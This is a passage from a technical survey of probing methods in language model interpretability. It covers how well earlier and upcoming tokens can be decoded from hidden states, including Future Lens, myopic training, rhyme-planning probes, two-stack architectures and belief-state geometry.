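Some linear decoders target the whole word instead of the fragment. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) took the hidden state at the last token of a word in Llama-2-7b and multiplied it by the combined value and output matrices of 80 attention heads. Heads that copy exact tokens brought out spelling, so that "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" came close to "dancing". Heads that copy meanings brought out relations such as those between countries and capitals. Information about a word's spelling can therefore still be decoded linearly at its last token.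 The model itself also seems to read this information there. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), the heads that copy whole words attended to the last fragment of "windowpane", while those that copy single tokens attended to the next token.

### What the injectivity proof adds

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts give different vectors, and they conclude that a probe's failure can't mean that the information is missing. They are right in the strict sense, since replacing *el* with any other token changes the vector at *Tower* at least slightly.

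The proof doesn't establish how large the change is or whether a linear probe or the next layer can use it. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. The increase doesn't show that earlier tokens become easier to read with depth, because the vectors may also get longer and the prompts behind the closest pair needn't differ in their most recent tokens. Calling a token "lost" can therefore only mean that the decoders tried so far can't recover it.

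### Which test separates which explanation

When the curve for offset −1 falls at *Tower*, the following tests narrow down the cause. They are in order of increasing effort.

1. **Compare positions.** Plot the conditional gain separately for the last tokens of names, the first tokens of names, and one-token words. A similar decline everywhere suggests general fading. A sharp drop only at the ends of names suggests merging. Invented names are a useful addition, because a model can't have a stored feature for them.

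2. **Retrain the linear probe on word-final tokens alone.** If it recovers *el*, including in names that it never saw in training, the model has only changed the direction in which it stores the token.

3. **Add training text and score familiar and new names separately.** If accuracy rises only for names in the training text, the probe is recognizing whole names, which is evidence of merging. If it stays low for both, the token may be lost or in nonlinear form.

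4. **Train an MLP probe and test it on new names.** Success there means that the vector still holds *el* as a separate token, in nonlinear form. Success only on familiar names again points to merging, because the MLP can memorize how each name is spelled.

5. **Have the model repeat the name from the vector.** If it can spell real names but not invented ones, it is probably working from a merged feature. If it can spell both, the fragments themselves have survived.

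6. **Remove the MLP updates that write the name, and run the original probe again.** If *el* stays readable for longer than after removing random updates, merging caused the drop. This is the most direct test, but it requires finding the right updates first.

When a curve falls and later rises, the token may have stayed in the vector in another form, or it may have been copied in again. In the probes of Rizwan and colleagues, the current token partly recovered after the middle layers, then faded again near the top. In a causal model, earlier positions can't supply *Tower* except as a guess from context, so a recovery at offset 0 means that the token was there all along. A recovery at offset −1 doesn't show this, because a later head can copy *el* again from the position where it occurs. Blocking attention from *Tower* to all earlier positions, starting at the layer where the curve is lowest,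 distinguishes the two cases. If *el* still becomes readable again, it had stayed in the vector in another form.

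## Reading earlier and upcoming tokens from the same vector

A researcher can probe the vector at *el* in "The Eiffel Tower is" for the previous token, *iff*, and for the next token, *Tower*. Both probes have the same form and can use the same saved vectors. In a causal model, though, the vector depends on *iff* and not on *Tower*, so a probe that finds *Tower* has read a prediction, while one that finds *iff* may have read a record of that token.

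### What limits a probe in each direction

Guessing from the current token alone is equally hard in both directions. Kim's bigram baselines have a loss of 5.241 nats for the next token and 5.236 for the previous one. They are so close for a reason. Write *H* for entropy, the lowest average log loss any predictor can reach. If the statistics of the text are the same throughout a document, then

$$H(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = H(x_{t-1},x_t) - H(x_t) = H(x_t,x_{t+1}) - H(x_t) = H(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)$$

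The asymmetry comes from what the model has read. Once it has read the text up to position *t*, the previous token is certain, so a perfect record would let a probe reach a loss of zero. An upcoming token is still uncertain. The hidden state is a function of the text so far, so for any *k* ≥ 1 the probe's expected loss satisfies

$$L(x_{t+k}\mid h_t^{(l)}) \geq H(x_{t+k}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

A larger model can't lower the right-hand side, which generally rises with *k*.

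Kim's 12-layer transformer shows roughly how much this matters. Its own loss on the next token is about 2.87 nats, so a probe that matched the model would gain about 2.4 nats over the bigram baseline. At offset −1 the largest possible gain is the full 5.24 nats, and the probe at layer 10 gained 3.08. At the top layer the order is reversed, with a gain of 1.55 nats for the next token and 1.26 for the previous one. (The comparison is approximate, because the probes merged rare tokens into one class and the model did not.)

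This limit disappears when the model generates the text itself by greedy decoding, always picking the most likely token. The prompt then determines the continuation, and a probe's accuracy is limited only by how much of the model's later computation it can reproduce. Several studies of upcoming tokens use greedy text, so their accuracies are likely to be higher than they would be on human writing.

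When text is sampled randomly, researchers can directly estimate the limit on how well it can be predicted. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict the length of a model's answer from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B on school math problems, the probe was off by 42.3 tokens on average, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median length. The researchers then had the model answer each problem ten times. An answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average, which is about the smallest error any predictor could achieve from the prompt alone. The probe therefore achieved 69% of the possible improvement over guessing the median. A regression on the prompt's length and wording achieved about half the probe's improvement.

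### What earlier tokens already predict

Suppose that probes can read the last *k* tokens from a hidden state. Anyone who has those tokens and a table of n-gram frequencies can predict the next token, and also the one after it. Write *c* for the tokens $x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t$. The prediction for offset +2 sums over every possible next token *v*:

$$P(x_{t+2}\mid c) = \sum_v P(v\mid c)\,P(x_{t+2}\mid c, v)$$

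Suppose *E*, *iff* and *el* can all be read from the vector at *el*. Suppose also, using invented probabilities, that *Tower* comes next 80% of the time, and that *is* follows *Tower* 30% of the time and any other next token 5% of the time. The probability of *is* at offset +2 is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 25%. If *is* is the most likely candidate, a decoder that predicts it will be right a quarter of the time, even if the model has computed nothing about that position.

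A linear probe can't use the whole n-gram table. If the hidden state is a sum of one direction per stored token, as in the estimate of how many tokens fit, the probe's score for a candidate *v* is

$$w_v\cdot h_t = \sum_{i=-(k-1)}^{0} w_v\cdot u_{i,\,x_{t+i}}$$

Each stored token contributes separately to the probe's prediction. The probe can learn that *is* often appears two tokens after *el* and three after *iff*, but not anything that depends on the combination of *E*, *iff* and *el*, unless the model has already merged them into a feature.

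A probe for upcoming tokens therefore needs two baselines:

- An additive model, which is a linear classifier trained on the identities of the last *k* tokens. It shows what a linear probe could predict from a plain record of those tokens.
- A small language model that sees only the last *k* tokens and predicts offset +2. It approximates what any decoder could predict from them.

If the probe beats the additive model but not the small language model, the network has probably combined its recent tokens in a useful way. If it beats both, the vector contains information from farther back, or the result of a computation that the small model can't do. The gain for offset +2 is

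$$G_{+2}^{(l)} = L(x_{t+2}\mid c) - L(x_{t+2}\mid h_t^{(l)})$$

The natural value for *k* is the number of earlier tokens that probes can read at that layer. Since this number is unknown for most models, it is better to report the gain for several values of *k*.

Giving the true next token to both the probe and the baseline tests whether the vector contains anything about offset +2 beyond what it contains about +1. The same correction separates information about *iff* from information about *el* when probing backward from *Tower*.

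### Four ways to read ahead in GPT-J

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to read upcoming tokens from one hidden state. It used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and text from the Pile. The targets were GPT-J's own predictions at offsets +1 to +4.

One linear method maps the hidden state directly to vocabulary scores. A second maps it to the final hidden state at a later position, then applies GPT-J's own unembedding.

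The other two methods move the hidden state into a different text. For example, one can take the vector at *in* from "Madison Square Garden is located in" and insert it, at the same layer, at the last token of an unrelated prompt. If GPT-J continues with "New York City", the vector contained enough information to produce that answer. Pal and colleagues did this first with four fixed prompts, then with a prompt of ten trainable vectors, which they tuned separately for each layer.

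The table gives accuracy for offset +2 at layer 14. The figures for the four methods are averages of the published results for short and long tokens, weighted by how common each kind was in the test.

| Method | Accuracy at offset +2 |
|---|---|
| Bigram baseline | 20.1% |
| Fixed prompt | about 20% |
| Linear map to a later hidden state | about 25% |
| Linear probe over the vocabulary | about 25% |
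| Learned prompt | about 49% |

Pal and colleagues report that the learned prompt's accuracy peaked at more than 48% in the middle of the network, whereas accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer.

The linear results are much weaker evidence than the headline figure. They beat the bigram baseline by about five percentage points on 1,000 test tokens, and each accuracy has a sampling error of a little over one point, so the difference is probably real but small. The probes may also have been undertrained. The vocabulary probe has about 206 million weights but only 100,000 training examples, about two per vocabulary entry.

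The learned prompt had an advantage over the linear probes. According to the published formula, GPT-J also received the true token at offset +1 before it predicted the token at offset +2. The test then measures, for example, how well GPT-J predicts *York* from the vector and the word *New*, and most language models would do well on that with very little context. Because the decoder is GPT-J itself, it can also use the many n-grams it has learned.

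The sampling also inflates accuracy, so the 48% should not be taken as an estimate for ordinary text. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, which are easier than average. Accuracy depended strongly on how predictable the text was, ranging from 26% where the model's confidence in its next token was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%.

One of their examples shows why a longer n-gram baseline matters. At *from* in "Marty McFly from", the learned prompt recovers "Back to the Future" in the upper layers. A good guesser who saw only those three words would give the same answer, so this may not be foresight. A useful control would compute the hidden state from just the last three or four tokens, insert it in the same way, and measure how much accuracy drops. Multi-word names were no easier to anticipate than other text, with accuracies of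 44%, 42% and 37% at offsets +2, +3 and +4.

### Whether models prepare for later tokens

Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations for why upcoming tokens are readable. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes some features because they will be useful at later positions, even though they don't help with the current prediction. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that help predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones.

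They tested these with myopic training, their name for training without the gradient from later positions. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture and 64-token texts, the results were:

| Model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| No attention to earlier positions | 5.33 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic, reading the hidden states of an ordinary model | 3.26 |

Reading earlier positions improves prediction by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model gets 94% of that benefit, which favors the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The last row shows that a position could improve its own prediction by 0.02 nats if it never had to store anything for others. Using a different method, Monea and colleagues found that separating storage from prediction gave about 0.02 nats more improvement than the extra computation alone. The two experiments used very different text lengths, so the agreement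 may be partly luck.

The gap can be larger. On a synthetic task that required preparation, myopic models did little better than always answering zero. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a loss of 3.29 nats with myopic training and 2.53 without it. That gap is six times as large as the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. The experiments differ in text, model size and training, and no one has worked out which of these differences matters.

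Rofin and colleagues also tested the two explanations in the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They removed, one at a time, features found by a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting hidden states into simpler parts), and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions farther ahead. These maps relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions than on features that mainly affected the next one.

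They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence that linear probes predict later tokens from features built for the next token, but it doesn't show that models rarely prepare for later positions. The record of *el* at *Tower* clearly helps later positions, since an induction head can use it when "Eiffel" comes up again. But it barely helps predict which token will come three positions later. A model could therefore store a lot of information for later use without any of it predicting specific upcoming tokens.

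### Probes for planned words

Researchers who study planning test whether a model has chosen a word well before writing it. A probe with a fixed offset is badly suited to this, because the planned word may be five tokens away in one text and nine in another. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes in its review of earlier studies that the probes' designers had fixed the distance in advance.

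Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested ordinary text and rhyming couplets. On greedy continuations of text from the Pile, linear probes became less accurate with each additional token ahead. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. They would probably have stopped beating an n-gram baseline even sooner.

In a rhyming couplet, after a line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the model has to end the next line with a rhyme, such as *night*. Probes on the newline between the two lines predicted the rhyming word far better than the eight-token probes predicted ordinary text, although the word was about eight tokens away on average.

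But *fright* is only one or two tokens before the newline. If a probe can read *fright*, it can predict *night* from the rhyme alone. Ma and Rui found three heads in Gemma-3-27B that gave at least 95% of their attention at the newline to the rhyme word, so the newline's vector probably contains information about that word. A classifier that sees only the first rhyme word would be the right baseline for claims about a planned word.

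They then tested whether the models used this information by replacing the hidden state at the newline with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of completions to the other rhyme. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes could read the rhyme at the newline in those models. They kept reading the rhyme from the rhyme word instead. Even the Gemma result doesn't show whether the newline's hidden state encodes a planned word or only the sound that word has to match.

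Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding upcoming tokens from a model's activations cannot establish that the model is planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 does no planning, yet its future tokens are perfectly predictable. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to write both a later word and words that lead up to that word.

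The simplest test uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with *an* because the next word is *accountant*. Qwen3-14B chose *an* in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always chose *a*. Suppressing the features for the planned word made the correct *an* less likely, and amplifying them helped on examples where the models had failed. In this test, the token at offset +2 is readable because the token at +1 depends on it. On couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme early but seldom adjusted the rest of the line to fit it.

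*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports inconclusive results even from stronger probes, MLPs that read every layer and every earlier position of a small model trained on an artificial grammar. Interventions are more informative. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses one that is easy to apply, adding a steering vector at a single token, such as a newline or a question mark, and measuring whether the rhyme or answer several tokens later changes.

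### Models with separate streams for storage and prediction

Because an ordinary transformer uses one vector for both storage and prediction, it is hard to say why the previous token becomes less readable near the top layer. Kim's two-stack models use a *state* stack to process the text and a *prediction* stack, with its own weights, to predict the next token. The prediction stack starts from its own embedding of the current token, and at each position it can attend to the state vectors at that position and earlier ones. It never writes to the state stack, and only its last layer produces the next-token prediction.

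Kim built two versions. Each prediction layer reads the state layer at the same depth in *Two-tower*, and the final state layer in *Sequential*. The table gives probe losses, in nats, at the top of each stream for both versions and for the two-slot design by Monea and colleagues, which uses one set of weights for both state and prediction.

| Model and stream | Previous token | Next token |
|---|---|---|
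| Transformer, single stream | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| Sequential, state | 2.03 | 4.8 to 5.1 |
| Sequential, prediction | 4.45 | 3.51 |
| Two-tower, state | 2.93 | 4.8 to 5.1 |
| Two-tower, prediction | 4.35 | 3.52 |
| Two-slot design, state | 2.70 | 5.35 |
| Two-slot design, prediction | 4.29 | 3.61 |
| Bigram baseline | 5.24 | 5.24 |

The state streams keep the previous token but predict the next one barely better than the bigram baseline. The prediction streams predict the next token better but lose information about the previous one. In Sequential's prediction stack, the loss for the previous token rose from 3.44 nats at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while the loss for the next token fell.

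The attention heads show a similar split between the two stacks. In Sequential, the strongest previous-token head in the state stack put 71% of its attention on the previous token, compared with 17% for the strongest one in the prediction stack. Heads in the prediction stack were better at finding the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Removing the three strongest previous-token heads from the state stack raised the loss on induction tokens by 0.137 nats, compared with 0.010 for removing control heads.

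These results make it unlikely that the previous token fades in the late layers of ordinary transformers simply because each layer adds more material on top of it. Sequential's state stack is also 12 layers deep, and the previous token is still easy to read at the top. Sequential has about twice as many parameters as the transformer, not counting the vocabulary tables. A version with six layers in each stack has the same number as the transformer, and its loss at the top of the state stack was 1.95 nats.

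More likely, the last layers of an ordinary transformer lose the record as they turn the vector into a prediction. This fits where the loss occurs, since no later position reads the output of layer 12. A prediction stack never has to store anything for other positions, and its record fades over many layers rather than only the last two.

Having layers that read the record can't be the full explanation, though. Nothing reads the top state layer in the two-slot design, yet that layer's previous-token loss was 2.70 nats, lower than in Two-tower, where the last prediction layer reads the top state layer. This comparison is weak because the two training runs of the two-slot design differed by 0.6 nats.

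Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, found a similar order of computation in transformers trained to supply the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar. Early in training, the models relied on the one or two tokens just before the missing one and used only the first few layers. Once trained, they represented the most abstract structure of the sentence in the middle layers and used the second half of the network to refine the prediction. Storing information for later positions can't explain this order, because no positions followed the final one. Collecting context first and predicting afterward may therefore be a good strategy for prediction alone.

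Training an ordinary 12-layer transformer with no attention in its top three layers would help separate the two causes, because later positions couldn't use the vectors above layer 9. If the previous token stays readable because the model stores it for later positions, the drop should start about three layers earlier. If the drop stays in the last two layers, the model probably just doesn't need more layers than that to form its prediction. The probes should also receive the current token as an input, since some of the drop in Kim's curves may come from the vectors losing information about that token.

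### Pasts that lead to the same future

How much of the past should a perfect predictor keep? Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, answer this with the idea of a belief state. They assume that a process with hidden states generates the text. The reader never sees these states, but can work out a probability for each one from the tokens so far. Write *η* for this list of probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ for the matrix whose entries give the probability of moving from one state to another while producing token *x*. After seeing *x*, the new belief is

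$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Two pasts that lead to the same belief have the same distribution over everything that can follow. A model can merge them without making any prediction worse, now or later.

One of their examples is a process that repeats 0, 1, and a random bit. It has three hidden states, and it produces 0 from $S_0$, 1 from $S_1$, and the random bit from $S_R$. A reader who starts without knowing the state gives each state a probability of 1/3.

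Suppose the first token is 1. The process was either in $S_1$, with probability 1/3, or in $S_R$ with a random bit of 1, with probability 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a belief of 2/3 that the process is now in $S_R$ and 1/3 that it is now in $S_0$. If the next token is 0, the same calculation gives 1/2 each for $S_0$ and $S_1$. The table shows this and a few other cases.

| Tokens so far | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
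|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sequences 1 0 and 0 1 lead to the same prediction for the next token but very different predictions for offset +2. A model that merged these two pasts would predict the next token equally well but could do worse on the one after it. The sequences 0 1 0 and 0 1 1 lead to the same belief, so a model can discard the last bit permanently. Even though that bit is the current token, it has no predictive value once the model represents its position in the cycle.

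Shai and colleagues tested the theory on two other small processes. In one, each group of three bits consists of two random bits followed by their XOR. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The researchers trained a transformer on this process and fitted a linear regression from its hidden states to the beliefs. The regression recovered the beliefs poorly from the final layer but well from all the layers together. In the second case, the distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95. Differences in next-token predictions explained much less, with an R² of 0.31.

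The transformer therefore kept distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token, and those distinctions were no longer clear in its last layer. In the other process, different beliefs usually lead to different next-token predictions, and the beliefs stayed readable through the last layer. Kim's models show the same pattern.

Rofin and colleagues also found this in a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could read squares that had no effect on the next legal moves, but less accurately than squares that did, and the difference grew with depth.

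The theory explains why a model benefits from having more information than its next prediction requires, but it doesn't require each vector to contain that information. A recurrent network passes a single state from one token to the next, so it can't recover a distinction that the state has lost, whereas a transformer can attend to the earlier tokens again. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences for transformers are less obvious, and they hypothesize that the layers at each position together hold the full belief.

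Ordinary language is also much more complex than these examples, which have at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that the beliefs needed for real text would not fit in a model's activation vector, so the model would have to compress them. Exact merging is probably also rare. *Color* and *colour* mean the same thing, but the choice affects whether American or British spellings are likely in the rest of the document. Any passage may also be quoted later, so almost every earlier token slightly affects the probabilities of later ones.

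For earlier tokens, this suggests that readability should depend on how much a token still affects later predictions. One could take pairs of texts that differ in a single token, run the model on the same continuation of both, and measure how much its predictions differ over the next 50 tokens. Probes at the positions just after the differing token would show how well it can still be read at each layer. If models mainly discard information that has no further use, readability should decline in earlier layers for tokens with little effect on later predictions than for tokens with a large effect.
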